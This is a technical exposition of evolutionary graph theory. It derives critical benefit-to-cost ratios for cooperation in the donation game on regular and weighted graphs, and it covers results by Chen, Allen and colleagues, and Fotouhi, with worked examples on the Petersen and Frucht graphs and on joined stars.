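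The theorem is still correct because it needs only averages over the whole graph. For two different nodes x and y, the meeting time M(x,y) is ½ plus its average value after one of the lines has taken a step. When we sum this equation over all N(N−1) ordered pairs of different nodes, the ½ terms add up to N(N−1)/2. Because each node has k neighbours, every meeting time would appear equally often on both sides if the pairs with x = y were included. Leaving them out removes N·M₁ from the right-hand side, so N·M₁ = N(N−1)/2, and M₁ is still (N−1)/2. Chen and colleagues avoid hitting times differently, by calculating how quickly neutral drift removes variation from the population.

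| Random steps between the two starting nodes | Probability of never meeting, infinite lattice | Average meeting time, any regular graph | Petersen graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p | (N−1)/2 | 4.5 |
| 2 | p | (N−2)/2 | 4 |
| 3 | (1 + 1/k)p | (N−3)/2 + N/(2k) | 5.17 |

On the Petersen graph, b(M₃ − M₁) − cM₂ is therefore (2/3)b − 4c, which is positive if b/c > 6.

The third column contains no detail of the graph other than N and k. Graphs with the same N and k can still be very different. For example, 100 nodes with three neighbours each can form two 50-cycles joined node to node, or a random regular graph. Lines from two randomly chosen nodes take about 330 units of time to meet on the joined cycles and roughly 100 on the random graph. Yet lines from neighbouring nodes take 49.5 on average on both, because a neighbouring pair on the joined cycles is more likely to meet early. The donation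 game under death-birth updating depends only on meeting times for lines that start at most three steps apart, and on a regular graph N and k fix the averages of these times.

### The theorem for both update rules

Suppose n cooperators start on random nodes of a regular graph, where n is between 1 and N − 1. Under death-birth updating, Chen's Theorem 1 gives their fixation probability as

n/N + w × n(N−n)/[2N(N−1)] × [b(N−2k) − ck(N−2)] + O(w²).

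Cooperation is favoured if the last bracket is positive. If N > 2k, the critical ratio is k(N−2)/(N−2k), the same ratio that Taylor and colleagues found for symmetric graphs.

On the Petersen graph the bracket is 4b − 24c. With b = 8, c = 1 and a single cooperator, the fixation probability is about 0.1 + 0.4w. At w = 0.01 it is 0.104, so the cooperator still dies out about nine times out of ten. Five randomly placed cooperators take over with probability 0.5 + 1.11w. The number of cooperators changes the size of the effect but not its sign, so the critical ratio is the same for every n.

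Imitation updating combines k contests of the death-birth kind with two contests between neighbours, as in pair approximation. In a contest between neighbours the cooperator's lead is proportional to

b(M₂ − M₁) − cM₁.

This is negative for positive b and c because M₂ is smaller than M₁. The same expression governs birth-death updating on a regular graph, where all contests are between neighbours. On the Petersen graph, the three death-birth contests contribute 2b − 12c and the other two contribute −b − 9c. The total is b − 21c, so the critical ratio is 21.

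For a general regular graph the fixation probability under imitation is

n/N + w × kn(N−n)/[2(k+1)N(N−1)] × [b(N−2k−2) − c((k+2)N − 2k − 2)] + O(w²),

and the critical ratio is

(b/c)* = [(k+2)N − 2k − 2]/(N − 2k − 2), provided N > 2k + 2.

Lehmann and colleagues had already derived this condition with inclusive fitness methods, but Chen's proof does not require the graph to be symmetric. With b = 8 and c = 1, a lone cooperator on the Petersen graph fixes with probability 0.1 − 0.975w under imitation, so whether selection helps or harms it depends on the update rule.

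| Graph | N | k | Critical ratio, death-birth | Critical ratio, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 10 | 2 | 2.67 | 8.5 |
| Cube | 8 | 3 | 9 | infinite |
| Petersen graph | 10 | 3 | 6 | 21 |
| Frucht graph | 12 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| Any regular graph | 100 | 3 | 3.13 | 5.35 |
| Any regular graph | 100 | 4 | 4.26 | 6.56 |

Earlier proofs assumed a symmetry that the Frucht graph lacks, so they did not apply to it. The Frucht graph has the same critical ratios as the hexagonal prism, a highly symmetric graph that also has 12 nodes with three neighbours each.

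The theorem also makes the rule of Ohtsuki and colleagues precise. Fix k and a benefit-to-cost ratio R = b/c above k. Under death-birth updating, weak selection favours cooperation on every k-regular graph with

N > 2k(R−1)/(R−k).

For example, if k = 3 and R = 3.5, selection favors cooperation on every 3-regular graph with more than 30 nodes. If R is below k, selection opposes cooperation on every k-regular graph. The same holds for imitation with k + 2 in place of k, except that the graph must have more than 2(k+1)(R−1)/(R−k−2) nodes for selection to favor cooperation.

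### Limits of the theorem

The constant in the error term depends on the graph and the update rule. For each graph, the first-order term decides the outcome over some range of w, but the theorem does not give one range for all graphs with the same N and k. The proof can be used to work out a range for a given graph because, as Chen and colleagues point out, its error bound is explicit in w and in the rate at which the population becomes uniform. Populations that stay mixed for longer leave more time for second-order effects, so the joined 50-cycles may need weaker selection than the random graph, although their critical ratios are equal. The theorem does not address how w must shrink as N grows, because it holds the graph fixed.

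At the critical ratio, the first-order term is zero, so the theorem does not determine whether selection helps or harms cooperation. This happens for the Petersen graph under death-birth updating when b/c = 6.

The formulas also apply only when the cooperators start on random nodes. Chen and colleagues later found that the critical ratio can be different when several cooperators are deliberately arranged. The formulas do not apply to graphs whose nodes have different numbers of neighbours. Chen's expansion also holds on those graphs, with each node weighted by its degree, but the meeting times then depend on the details of the graph. Wang and colleagues still expect the results for regular graphs to remain useful, because researchers studying a new mechanism will prefer a regular graph as a baseline.

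Finally, the game must be additive, but it need not be a pure donation game. The strong-selection example on the cycle added a fixed income of 2 per encounter to a donation game with b = 9 and c = 1. On a regular graph everyone has the same number of encounters, so the fixed income only weakens selection. On the Petersen graph, selection at w = 0.1 with the fixed income is equivalent to selection at w = 0.0625 without it.

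The donation game's critical ratio determines σ, so the averages for pairs are enough to compare the two strategies' fixation probabilities even when a game is not additive, though they do not give either probability by itself. Chen's theorem therefore extends the death-birth formula for σ from symmetric graphs to every regular graph. On the Frucht graph, σ is 1.5, so in the coordination game with b = 0, c = 1 and d = 2, weak selection favours the efficient strategy over the safe one if a exceeds 2.67.

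## 2016: the starting arrangement of cooperators

Chen's 2013 theorem applies to cooperators who start on random nodes, but cooperators are usually arranged in some particular way. Migrants may settle side by side, and someone spreading a habit through a social network can choose whom to recruit first. Every mixed population that arises during the process is also a particular arrangement.

*Strategic initial placement promotes evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016), an early version of their paper on fixation probabilities, gave the critical benefit-to-cost ratio for every starting arrangement of cooperators on every regular graph. In a population of N, selection favours n cooperators in a given arrangement if their chance of taking over exceeds n/N, their chance under neutral drift.

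### Four frequencies

Under death-birth updating the critical ratio depends on N, k and four "local frequencies", each of which is the chance of an event on a short random walk from a random node:

- f₁, that the first step leads to a cooperator;
- f₀, that the first step leads to a defector;
- f₁₀, that the first step leads to a cooperator and the next step from there to a defector;
- g, that of two separate one-step walks from the same node, the first leads to a cooperator and the second to a defector.

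The formula is

(b/c)* = k(N·f₁f₀ − f₁₀) / (N·f₁f₀ − k·f₁₀ − k·g),

provided the denominator is positive. If it is not, no positive ratio is high enough.

On a regular graph f₁ is n/N and f₀ is (N−n)/N, so only f₁₀ and g depend on where the cooperators are. Both come down to counting. Let X be the number of edges that join a cooperator to a defector. Let R be the number of rival pairs, meaning a cooperator and a defector who have a neighbour in common and would compete for its place. A pair with two common neighbours counts twice. Then f₁₀ = X/(kN) and g = R/(k²N), and the formula becomes

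(b/c)* = [k·n(N−n) − X] / [n(N−n) − X − R/k].

A lone cooperator has X = k and R = k(k−1), which gives the familiar k(N−2)/(N−2k).

### Where the terms come from

Cooperation gains when a cooperator's neighbours cooperate more often than its competitor's neighbours do. Let T₁, T₂ and T₃ be the total expected time, under neutral drift, for which a random node holds a cooperator while the node one, two or three random steps away holds a defector. The first-order effect of selection is then proportional to

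b(T₃ − T₁) − cT₂.

This is the expression from Chen's 2013 proof, with times that depend on the start in place of average meeting times.

T₁ depends only on n, the starting number of cooperators. Under neutral drift, the number of cooperators is as likely to rise as to fall whenever it changes, so it changes n(N−n) times on average before one type takes over. Every change happens across an edge between a cooperator and a defector, so T₁ = n(N−n)/(2N).

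The other two totals follow from Chen's relations between meeting times, with one change. Until either of two lines of descent has moved, which takes half a unit of time on average, the two nodes still hold their starting types. For lines on neighbouring nodes this wait adds f₁₀/2 to T₁, so T₂ = T₁ − f₁₀/2. The same reasoning for lines that start two steps apart, with the chance 1/k that they start on the same node, gives T₃ = T₂ + T₁/k − g/2. Hence

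T₃ − T₁ = T₁/k − (f₁₀ + g)/2.

The term T₁/k is the advantage cooperators gain from clusters that form through drift. The term (f₁₀ + g)/2 is their disadvantage at the start, when most of their neighbors may be defectors, and good initial placement reduces it.

### Two cooperators on the Petersen graph

Two cooperators on the Petersen graph are either neighbours or two steps apart.

| Start | n(N−n) | X | R | Critical ratio |
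|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cooperator | 9 | 3 | 6 | 24/4 = 6 |
| Two neighbours | 16 | 4 | 12 | 44/8 = 5.5 |
| Two cooperators two steps apart | 16 | 6 | 10 | 42/6.67 = 6.3 |

Two neighbouring cooperators have only four edges to defectors, because the edge between them joins two cooperators. Cooperators two steps apart have six. They have slightly fewer rival pairs (a cooperator and a defector next to the same node), because they share a neighbour and are not rivals there, but this gain is too small to make up for the two extra edges.

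The fixation probability is

n/N + (w/2N) × {b[n(N−n) − X − R/k] − c[k·n(N−n) − X]} + O(w²),

where w is the selection strength for accumulated payoffs. With b = 6 and c = 1, two neighbours take over with probability 0.2 + 0.2w and two cooperators at distance two with probability 0.2 − 0.1w. Of the 45 possible pairs, 15 are neighbours and 30 are not, so for a random pair the effects cancel. The critical ratio for random placement is therefore 6, as Chen's theorem requires. Averaging the two critical ratios themselves would give 6.03, which is slightly wrong. The quantities to average are the fixation probabilities, and so the numerators and denominators separately.

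The value 5.5 is also higher than 4.5, the value above which selection increases the expected number of cooperators in the first step from two neighbouring cooperators. Between 4.5 and 5.5, the expected number rises at first, but the population later passes through arrangements in which cooperators lose more than this initial gain.

The critical ratio varies more widely for larger groups on this graph. It is 5.25 for five cooperators in a ring and 7.5 for four cooperators, no two of whom are neighbours.

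### Best and worst arrangements on the Frucht graph

The 12-node Frucht graph shows how much the critical ratio can vary with the starting arrangement. *Fixation properties of multiple cooperator configurations on regular graphs* (Richter, 2018) calculated the structure coefficient σ of every arrangement on this graph, which gives the critical ratios below.

| Number of cooperators | Lowest critical ratio | Highest critical ratio |
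|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.42 | 5.40 |
| 3 | 3.90 | 6 |
| 4 | 3.83 | 5.73 |
| 5 | 3.64 | 5.75 |
| 6 | 3.81 | 5.76 |

The table stops at six cooperators because swapping all cooperators and defectors leaves X, R and n(N−n) unchanged. Seven cooperators, for example, have the same range as five.

In the best arrangement, five cooperators occupy the vertices of a square and a triangle that share an edge. Only three edges lead out of the group, and the critical ratio is 102/28, or about 3.64. Adding a sixth cooperator can only raise this ratio.

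The worst arrangement has three cooperators, each at least three steps from the others. Chen and colleagues call such cooperators isolated. They have no cooperating neighbours and no neighbours in common, so X and R are as large as n cooperators can make them, and the critical ratio is

k(N−n−1)/(N−n−2k+1).

This is the value for a lone cooperator in a population with n − 1 fewer members. Three isolated cooperators on the Frucht graph, which has 12 vertices, therefore have the same critical ratio, 6, as one cooperator on the Petersen graph, which has 10. Each cooperator added far from the others raises the critical ratio.

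Placing a second cooperator next to the first always helps if N > 2k. Two neighbours who have t neighbours in common have the critical ratio

[k(N−3) + 1]/(N − 2k + t/k),

which is below the lone cooperator's for any t. Triangles help further, because a common neighbour is a place for which the two do not compete with each other.

Richter applied these results to a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 4, 1 and 0, which is the donation game with b = 4 and c = 1 and with 1 added to every payoff. On the Frucht graph, weak selection opposes a lone cooperator in this game but favours three cooperators that form a triangle. The Franklin graph also has 12 nodes and k = 3 but has no triangles. Its lowest critical benefit-to-cost ratio for any arrangement is 4.06, above the game's ratio of 4, so weak selection does not favour cooperators wherever they start.

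Richter found that, across six graphs of this size, the critical ratio tends to be lower when the average distance between cooperators is shorter. The correlation is strong for small groups. In larger groups it weakens on the three graphs that are not vertex-transitive, and distance alone does not always determine the best arrangement.

Richter's *Properties of interaction networks, structure coefficients, and benefit-to-cost ratios* (2018) instead kept the arrangement fixed and changed the graph, using up to 10,000 regular graphs for each of many combinations of N and k. A lone cooperator had the same coefficient on every graph with the same N and k. For most other arrangements the coefficient varied in both directions, and very high and very low values were usually rare.

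### Adding cooperators can create or remove a threshold

On some small graphs, whether a finite critical benefit-to-cost ratio exists depends on the starting arrangement of cooperators. Chen and colleagues show one graph on which no ratio is high enough for a lone cooperator, but the threshold for a particular group of cooperators is 42. They show another on which the threshold for a lone cooperator is 28, but no ratio is high enough for a particular group. These numbers can be reproduced on two small graphs.

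On a ring of eight nodes, each joined to its two nearest nodes on either side, k = 4 and N = 2k, so the denominator for a lone cooperator is zero. For two adjacent cooperators, which have two neighbours in common, the denominator is small but positive, and the critical ratio is 42.

In a 3 × 3 grid where each individual's neighbours are everyone else in the same row or column, k is again 4, but N is 9. The critical benefit-to-cost ratio is 28 for a lone cooperator and 14.7 for three cooperators who fill a row. If the three sit on a diagonal, so that no two share a row or column, then X = 12 and R = 24, and the denominator is 18 − 12 − 6 = 0. Each defector starts with two cooperating neighbours and each cooperator with none. This initial disadvantage cancels the whole advantage that drift would later produce, however large the benefit.

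Chen and colleagues prove that if N > 2k, the threshold is finite for any group of cooperators with at most one more member than the largest number of isolated cooperators the graph can hold. On the grid that number is one, so every pair has a finite threshold, but a group of three may not, as the diagonal shows.

### Why a lone cooperator's place does not matter

For a lone cooperator, X and R are the same on every node of a regular graph, so its critical ratio doesn't depend on where it starts, even on the Frucht graph. However, McAvoy and Hauert found that its fixation probability on that graph does depend on the starting node, in both the donation game and the snowdrift game. They also proved that if two starting nodes give different fixation probabilities at some strength of selection, they do so at every sufficiently small positive strength.

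The two results are compatible because, in the donation game, the starting node changes the fixation probability only at order w². For small w, this probability is 1/12, plus a term proportional to w that is the same for all 12 nodes, plus a much smaller term that depends on the node. When b/c is above 5, the shared term is positive, and for small enough w it is larger than the differences between nodes. When b/c is exactly 5, the shared term is zero, so selection could favour a lone cooperator on some nodes and oppose it on others.

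The argument above does not cover the snowdrift game because that game is not additive. With a selection strength of 1, a cooperator on the best node was nearly 14% more likely to take over than one on the worst. The three best nodes were the only ones not in a triangle. For non-additive games, Chen and colleagues compare one strategy's chance of taking over from a given arrangement with the other's chance after the two strategies swap positions. This comparison again depends on a single σ.

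On the Frucht graph, a mutant with a fixed fitness of 2 has the same chance of taking over under birth-death updating wherever it starts. But McAvoy and Hauert calculated that the average time until one type takes over is different for each of the 12 starting nodes.

### Large populations

Rewriting the formula separates the part that depends on the arrangement:

(b/c)* = k + [(k−1)X + R] / [n(N−n) − X − R/k].

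The second term is positive whenever the critical ratio is finite, so no arrangement brings the ratio down to k. The term shrinks as the population grows. If s is the smaller of the number of cooperators and the number of defectors, then X is at most ks and R is at most k(k−1)s, while n(N−n) is at least sN/2. The second term is therefore at most 4k(k−1)/(N−4k+2) when N > 4k − 2. For k = 3, this bound is 0.27 with 100 individuals and 0.024 with 1,000.

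On two 50-cycles joined node to node, the critical benefit-to-cost ratio is 3.13 for a lone cooperator, 3.16 for twenty isolated cooperators, and 3.01 for fifty cooperators filling one unbroken half of the graph. On the Frucht graph, the ratio ranged from 3.64 to 6, depending on the starting arrangement. Careful placement helps most in small groups, where the best arrangement is also easiest to search for.

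Checking one arrangement is fast even in large populations, because counting X and R takes a number of operations proportional to k²N. Finding the best arrangement is harder, since there are 2ᴺ candidates. Chen and colleagues left open whether an algorithm can find it in a time that grows only as a power of N.

### Birth-death and imitation updating

Under birth-death updating no arrangement helps. The fixation probability from any start is

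n/N − (w/2N) × [bX + ck·n(N−n)] + O(w²),

which is below n/N for all positive b and c. Placement changes only how much the benefit hurts the cooperators. On the Petersen graph with b = 6 and c = 1, two neighbours take over with probability 0.2 − 3.6w, and two cooperators at distance two with probability 0.2 − 4.2w. Every additional edge to a defector is another route by which help strengthens a direct competitor.

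Imitation combines contests of both kinds, and the same totals T₁, T₂ and T₃ apply to it. On the Petersen graph, the critical ratio under imitation is 14.25 for two neighbouring cooperators, 27.75 for two cooperators at distance two, and 21 for a lone cooperator. The arrangement matters more under imitation than under death-birth updating, where the corresponding values are 5.5, 6.3 and 6.

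## 2017: a formula for any weighted graph

Apart from special cases such as the star, the exact critical ratios so far assume that every individual has the same number of neighbours, which is not true of real networks. Allen, Lippner and colleagues removed this assumption in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (2016; published in *Nature* in 2017). For death-birth updating, they found the critical ratio of every connected graph, with edges of any weight. Because the ratio no longer depends only on N and k, one has to solve a system of linear equations for the meeting times of random walks, then calculate the ratio from three averages of those times.

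### Coalescence times

Let w(i,j) be the weight of the edge between nodes i and j, the same in both directions. Neighbours joined by a heavier edge play together more often and are more likely to replace each other. The weighted degree w(i) is the sum of the weights of the edges at node i. If the individual on i dies under neutral drift, its neighbour on j replaces it with probability p(i,j) = w(i,j)/w(i). Each individual's payoff is the average over its games with its neighbours, using the same weights.

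A line of descent traced backwards is then a random walk with step probabilities p(i,j). The coalescence time τ(i,j) is the expected number of steps until two walks from i and j meet, if one of the two, chosen at random, moves at each step. Hence τ(i,i) = 0, and for two different nodes

τ(i,j) = 1 + ½ Σ p(i,k)τ(k,j) + ½ Σ p(j,k)τ(i,k),

with both sums over all nodes k. There is one equation and one unknown for each pair of nodes, and on a connected graph the solution is unique. On the Petersen graph it is 9 for neighbours and 12 for other pairs. These are the distances L of the 2007 calculation, which also counted births on two lines since their common ancestor. Chen's meeting times are half as large, because Chen's clock allowed two steps per unit of time.

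Suppose a random walk starts at node i with probability π(i) = w(i)/W, where W is the sum of all weighted degrees. Let t(n) be the average coalescence time between the two ends of the walk after n steps. On the Petersen graph, a one-step walk ends on a neighbour, so t(1) = 9. A two-step walk returns to its start one third of the time and otherwise ends on a non-neighbour, so t(2) = (2/3) × 12 = 8. If the walk has returned to its start, the third step leads to a neighbour, with coalescence time 9. If it is on a non-neighbour, the third step leads to a node whose average coalescence time with the start is (9 + 12 + 12)/3 = 11. So t(3) = (1/3) × 9 + (2/3) × 11 = 31/3.

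*The coalescent in finite populations with arbitrary, fixed structure* (Allen and McAvoy, 2022) extends the method of tracing ancestries backwards beyond graphs to any population whose size and structure stay fixed, including those with two sexes or several age classes.

### A cooperator and its rivals two steps away

The weight π(i) is the neutral fixation probability of a type that starts on node i, also called the node's reproductive value. As before, each cooperator counts as the π(i) of its node, so that only selection changes the expected total weight of cooperators.

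Suppose the individual on j dies. To first order, selection raises the chance that its neighbour on i fills the place by δ × p(j,i) × (payoff of i − average payoff of j's neighbours). The place itself counts with weight π(j), and π(j)p(j,i) equals π(i)p(i,j), since both are w(i,j)/W. Summing over all the neighbours j whose death would give i an opening, the expected gain of i is proportional to

π(i) × (payoff of i − average payoff two random steps from i).

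Selection therefore favours cooperators if, over the whole process, they earn more than the individuals two steps away.

The next step is to find how long two individuals have different types under neutral drift, starting from one cooperator on a random node. As in Chen's proof, they can differ only if their lines of descent have not met. In that case, the lines lead to two different founders, and the probability that one of them is the original cooperator is 2/N. The chance that either line moves in one time step is also 2/N, so the lines take N/2 × τ(i,j) time steps to meet on average. The two individuals therefore have different types for an expected 2/N × N/2 × τ(i,j) = τ(i,j) time steps. If one type takes over after T time steps on average, they have the same type for an expected T − τ(i,j) of those steps.

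This turns the comparison of payoffs into a comparison of times:

−cT + b[T − t(1)] > −c[T − t(2)] + b[T − t(3)].

On the left, a cooperator pays c throughout and receives b for as long as its partner, one step away, shares its type. On the right, a rival two steps away pays c for as long as it shares the cooperator's type. The rival's partner is three steps from the cooperator and gives b for as long as it shares that type. T cancels, which leaves

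ρC = 1/N + (δ/2N) × {b[t(3) − t(1)] − c·t(2)} + O(δ²)

and

(b/c)* = t(2)/[t(3) − t(1)].

For the Petersen graph this is 8 ÷ (4/3) = 6.

Allen and colleagues tested the ratio by simulation on random graphs of 100 nodes, with half a million runs per graph. With c = 1 and δ = 0.025, so that cooperating reduced fitness by 2.5%, the fixation probability crossed 1/N close to the predicted ratios. They also derived formulas for birth-death updating, for accumulated payoffs and for populations that play on one graph and reproduce on another.

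### Remeeting times and regular graphs

A second form of the formula is easier to use by hand. It uses the remeeting time τ(i), which is the expected number of steps until two walks that start together on node i meet again. One of them must first move to a neighbour, so τ(i) = 1 + Σ p(i,j)τ(i,j). The formula also uses p(i), the chance that a two-step walk from i returns to i, or equivalently that a neighbour chosen by i would choose i back.

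Extending a walk by one step lowers the average coalescence time between its ends by 1, for the same reason that the distance L fell by 1 in the 2007 calculation. The exception is a walk that has just returned to its start i. There the time rises from 0 to τ(i) − 1, which is τ(i) more than a fall of 1. On a graph without loops from a node to itself, this gives

t(2) = Σ π(i)τ(i) − 2 and t(3) − t(1) = Σ π(i)τ(i)p(i) − 2.

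Since p(i) is at most 1, t(3) − t(1) cannot exceed t(2). Every positive critical ratio is therefore at least 1, and Allen and colleagues prove that it is above 1 if there are more than two individuals.

For a very long walk the end no longer depends on the start. The average t(n) stops changing, and the chance of being back at node i settles at π(i). The falls and rises must then balance, so

Σ π(i)²τ(i) = 1.

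On a regular graph, every π(i) is 1/N, so the remeeting times average N, and every p(i) is 1/k. Therefore t(2) = N − 2 and t(3) − t(1) = N/k − 2, and dividing the first by the second gives Chen's ratio, k(N−2)/(N−2k). For the Petersen graph, t(2) = 10 − 2 = 8 and t(3) − t(1) = 10/3 − 2 = 4/3.

Allen and colleagues state that each remeeting time τ(i) on such a graph equals N. This is true on vertex-transitive graphs but not on the Frucht graph, where McAvoy notes that a quantity equal to −τ(i) varies from node to node. The critical benefit-to-cost ratio is unaffected because it depends only on the average remeeting time.

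### Stars

Each step of a walk on a star goes between the hub and a leaf. A walk of one or three steps therefore has the hub at one end and a leaf at the other, so t(3) = t(1). The critical ratio is infinite, as σ = 1 already implied.

This changes when we join m stars, each with n leaves, by connecting every hub to every other hub. Evaluating the formula for large n takes a few lines.

- The hubs together have half of the reproductive value, so π = 1/(2m) for each hub. A single leaf has so little that it hardly affects the identity above, which becomes m × τ(hub)/(2m)² = 1. So τ(hub) = 4m.
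- The return probability is close to 1 for a hub, because its neighbours are nearly all leaves with nowhere else to go. For a leaf it is close to 0. So t(3) − t(1) = ½ × 4m − 2 = 2m − 2.
- The linear equations give τ(leaf) = 2m + 2. So t(2) = ½ × 4m + ½ × (2m + 2) − 2 = 3m − 1.

The critical ratio for m stars is (3m−1)/(2m−2). It is 5/2 for two stars, 2 for three and 1.61 for ten, and it approaches 3/2 as the number of stars grows. Cooperation then succeeds at a ratio below the average number of neighbours, which is close to 2.

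The contests for vacant places explain the result. When a hub dies, the leaves that compete for its place have all had the same help from it. As on a single star, b therefore makes no difference to that contest. But if one star holds only cooperators and a star joined to it holds only defectors, a cooperator competing across the hub-to-hub edge earns about b − c and its rival earns about nothing. If b > c, cooperators win these contests more often than they would under drift alone. Adding stars increases the competition between stars relative to that within them.

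The way in which the stars connect matters less than the fact that they do.

| Graph, with many leaves per hub | Critical ratio |
|---|---|
| One star | infinite |
| One star whose leaves are also joined in pairs | 8 |
| Two stars, one with ten times as many leaves, hubs joined | 4.5 |
| Two equal stars, a leaf of one joined to the hub of the other | 3 |
| Two equal stars, a leaf of one joined to a leaf of the other | 2.8 |
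| Two equal stars, hubs joined | 2.5 |

The value for unequal stars comes from Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues (2018), in *Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution of cooperation*. They also found that stars whose hubs form a ring have the same ratio, (3m−1)/(2m−2), as stars whose hubs are all connected to each other.

The joined stars go beyond what regular graphs can do in other games too. The structure coefficient is

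σ = [t(2) + t(3) − t(1)]/[t(2) − t(3) + t(1)],

which is 5 for many joined stars, while unweighted regular graphs stay below 3. In the coordination game with b = 0, c = 1 and d = 2, the efficient strategy then wins if a exceeds 2.2.

### Strong partnerships

If a graph is large and every node's reproductive value is small compared with its return probability p(i), both sums in the formula are large and the 2s become negligible. The critical ratio is then approximately 1 divided by the average of the p(i), weighted by π(i)τ(i). Cooperation therefore does best when the p(i) are high, meaning that the neighbor a node chooses is likely to choose it back.

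The surest way to make choices mutual is to give each individual one strong tie. Suppose each individual's edge to one partner has weight w and all other edges have weight 1. Both the Petersen graph and the complete graph on ten nodes can be divided into five neighbouring pairs.

| Weight of the tie to the partner | Petersen graph | Complete graph of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | −9 |
| 2 | 4.57 | −10 |
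| 5 | 2.28 | −169 |
| 10 | 1.57 | 6 |
| 100 | 1.05 | 1.22 |

As w grows, both ratios approach 1. When a member of a pair dies, its partner's offspring nearly always fills the place, so the two are almost always of the same type. Members of cooperator pairs each get a payoff close to b − c, and members of defector pairs get close to nothing. In the rare cases when an offspring lands in another pair, it is more likely to come from the pair with the higher payoff, so in the limit any b above c is enough for selection to favor cooperation. On the complete graph, selection can favor cooperation only once w exceeds 2 + √N, or about 5.2 for ten individuals.

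A tie between two partners favors cooperation only if their offspring also spread along it. If offspring spread evenly over all the other places, the critical benefit-to-cost ratio for ten individuals stays at −9, even if each plays with only one partner.

Allen and colleagues interpret the result as support for the idea that stable partnerships are the backbone of cooperative societies. That is right within the model, but there a close partner is also the person most likely to take over one's place or habits.

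### Negative ratios, and how common they are

If t(3) is smaller than t(1), the critical ratio is negative and selection can favour only spite. The partners of a cooperator's rivals are then more like the cooperator than its own partners are, so increasing b hinders cooperation. For example, a hub with four leaves joined in two pairs has a ratio of −17, so weak selection favours bearing a cost of 1 to cause a harm of more than 17. With six paired leaves the ratio is 58, and it falls towards 8 as the number of leaves grows.

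Most small graphs do not support cooperation. Of the six connected graphs with four nodes, only the line has a positive critical ratio, which is 4. Of the 853 connected graphs with seven nodes, 400 have a positive ratio, 450 have a negative one, and three have an infinite one.

For larger populations, Allen and colleagues generated 1.3 million graphs of 100 to 150 nodes from ten random-graph models and solved the equations for each. In 71% of them the critical ratio was positive, so a sufficiently large benefit would favour cooperation. That share depends on the mix of models and parameters, so it is a poor estimate of the share among real networks. As the average degree rises, cooperation gets harder and eventually becomes impossible, but the critical ratio varies widely among graphs with the same average degree. Every positive ratio in the sample was above the graph's average degree.

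An earlier approximation used the expected degree of a random neighbour of a random individual. This is usually higher than the average degree, because well-connected individuals are neighbours of many others. For many graphs it was closer to the critical ratio than the average degree was, but the ratios still varied considerably around it. Even the full list of degrees does not determine the critical ratio, since two trees with six nodes can both have degrees 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 but different critical ratios.

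The same calculation works for observed networks.

| Network | Individuals | Average degree | Critical ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family, friends and co-workers in the Framingham Heart Study | 5,253 | 6.5 | 7.96 |
| Facebook friends | 4,039 | 43.7 | 48.5 |
| Co-authors in general relativity | 4,159 | 6.5 | 6.6 |

The weights in a network can matter more than which individuals are connected. Allen and colleagues used records of associations among Grevy's zebras and among Asiatic wild asses. If every observed association counts equally, both networks are so dense that they behave like populations without structure, but they can support cooperation if preferred companions get most of the weight.

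### Joining uncooperative communities

Joining graphs other than stars can also promote cooperation. Fotouhi and colleagues studied what happens when groups that each oppose cooperation on their own form a few ties with one another.

The clearest case is a set of complete graphs. Suppose each group has ten members, with ties of weight 1 within groups and ties of very small weight between them. Allen and colleagues' formula for groups of equal size gives these ratios.

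| Number of groups of ten | Critical ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 | −9 |
| 2 | 81 |
| 3 | 21 |
| 10 | 10.8 |
| Very many | 9 |

All of them follow from the formula for regular graphs with k = 9. The weak ties hardly change anyone's effective number of neighbours, but they increase the population size N, and cooperation becomes possible when N exceeds 2k. As the number of groups grows, the critical ratio approaches k.

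With two groups, the critical benefit-to-cost ratio rises sharply as the group sizes become unequal. For 20 individuals, it is 81 when the groups are equal, 102 for groups of 11 and 9, and 422 for groups of 12 and 8. For groups of 13 and 7, no benefit is large enough for selection to favor cooperation.

Fotouhi and colleagues connected two complete graphs of n members by a single edge and found that the critical ratio grows like n², consistent with the limit for faint ties, (n−1)². Putting one intermediary between the groups reduces the growth to 0.4n², and putting two in a row reduces it to 4n. For groups of 150, two intermediaries lower the ratio from about 22,500 to about 600. A ring of L groups has a ratio close to nL/(L−2) when n is large. Even with these improvements, a cooperative act would need to give its recipient hundreds of times what it costs the cooperator. Fotouhi and colleagues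 name better ways of connecting such groups as an open problem.

They also generated ten random graphs of 40 nodes with negative or very high critical ratios, and joined each pair by one edge in all 1,600 possible ways. In most cases the median ratio for a pair was much better than the ratios of its two parts. The improvement was smallest where one part strongly favoured spite. Another example used four random communities, three with negative ratios and one with a ratio of about 43. When each possible edge between communities was included with probability 0.01, the combined graph had a ratio of about 14.

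Finally, Fotouhi and colleagues used standard software to divide four real friendship networks into communities: two school classes, a karate club and a high school. In every case the whole network had a better ratio than any of its communities. Part of this must be an effect of size, as in the table above. Dividing a network reduces the population much more than the number of friends per person, and for a fixed number of neighbours a smaller population always has a higher ratio. They found no example in which joining two communities gave a much worse ratio than both had separately, though some pairs of favourable graphs did slightly worse together.

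### Where the first cooperator appears

On a regular graph, the critical ratio for a lone cooperator is the same wherever the cooperator starts. On other graphs, the starting node affects the chance of taking over even without selection. For two joined stars with ten leaves each, π(i) is 0.26 for a hub and 0.024 for a leaf. *Reproductive Value in Graph-structured Populations* (2013) had already shown that a type is more likely to take over if it first appears on a node of higher reproductive value, under both death-birth and birth-death updating.

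The formula of Allen and colleagues assumes that the first cooperator is equally likely to appear at any node. This assumption is natural for death-birth updating, since all individuals die equally often and each newborn is equally likely to be a mutant. It is less natural for birth-death updating, where the occupants of some nodes are replaced more often than others.

McAvoy and Allen extended the formula to any starting arrangement on any weighted graph. Their result is equivalent to changing only two terms in the calculation. The 1 in the equation for τ(i,j) becomes N/2 if nodes i and j start with different types and 0 if they start with the same type, and the baseline 1/N becomes the total reproductive value of the nodes where cooperators start.

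For two large stars with joined hubs, this gives a critical ratio of 2 if the first cooperator is on a hub and 3 if it is on a leaf. The value of 5/2 for random placement combines the two. The hubs are only two of the N nodes, but they account for half of the benefit term in the average because a cooperator who starts on a hub has much more influence. If b/c is 2.7, selection helps a cooperator on a hub and harms one on a leaf. "Selection favours cooperation" therefore describes an average over starting places and may not hold for a particular one.

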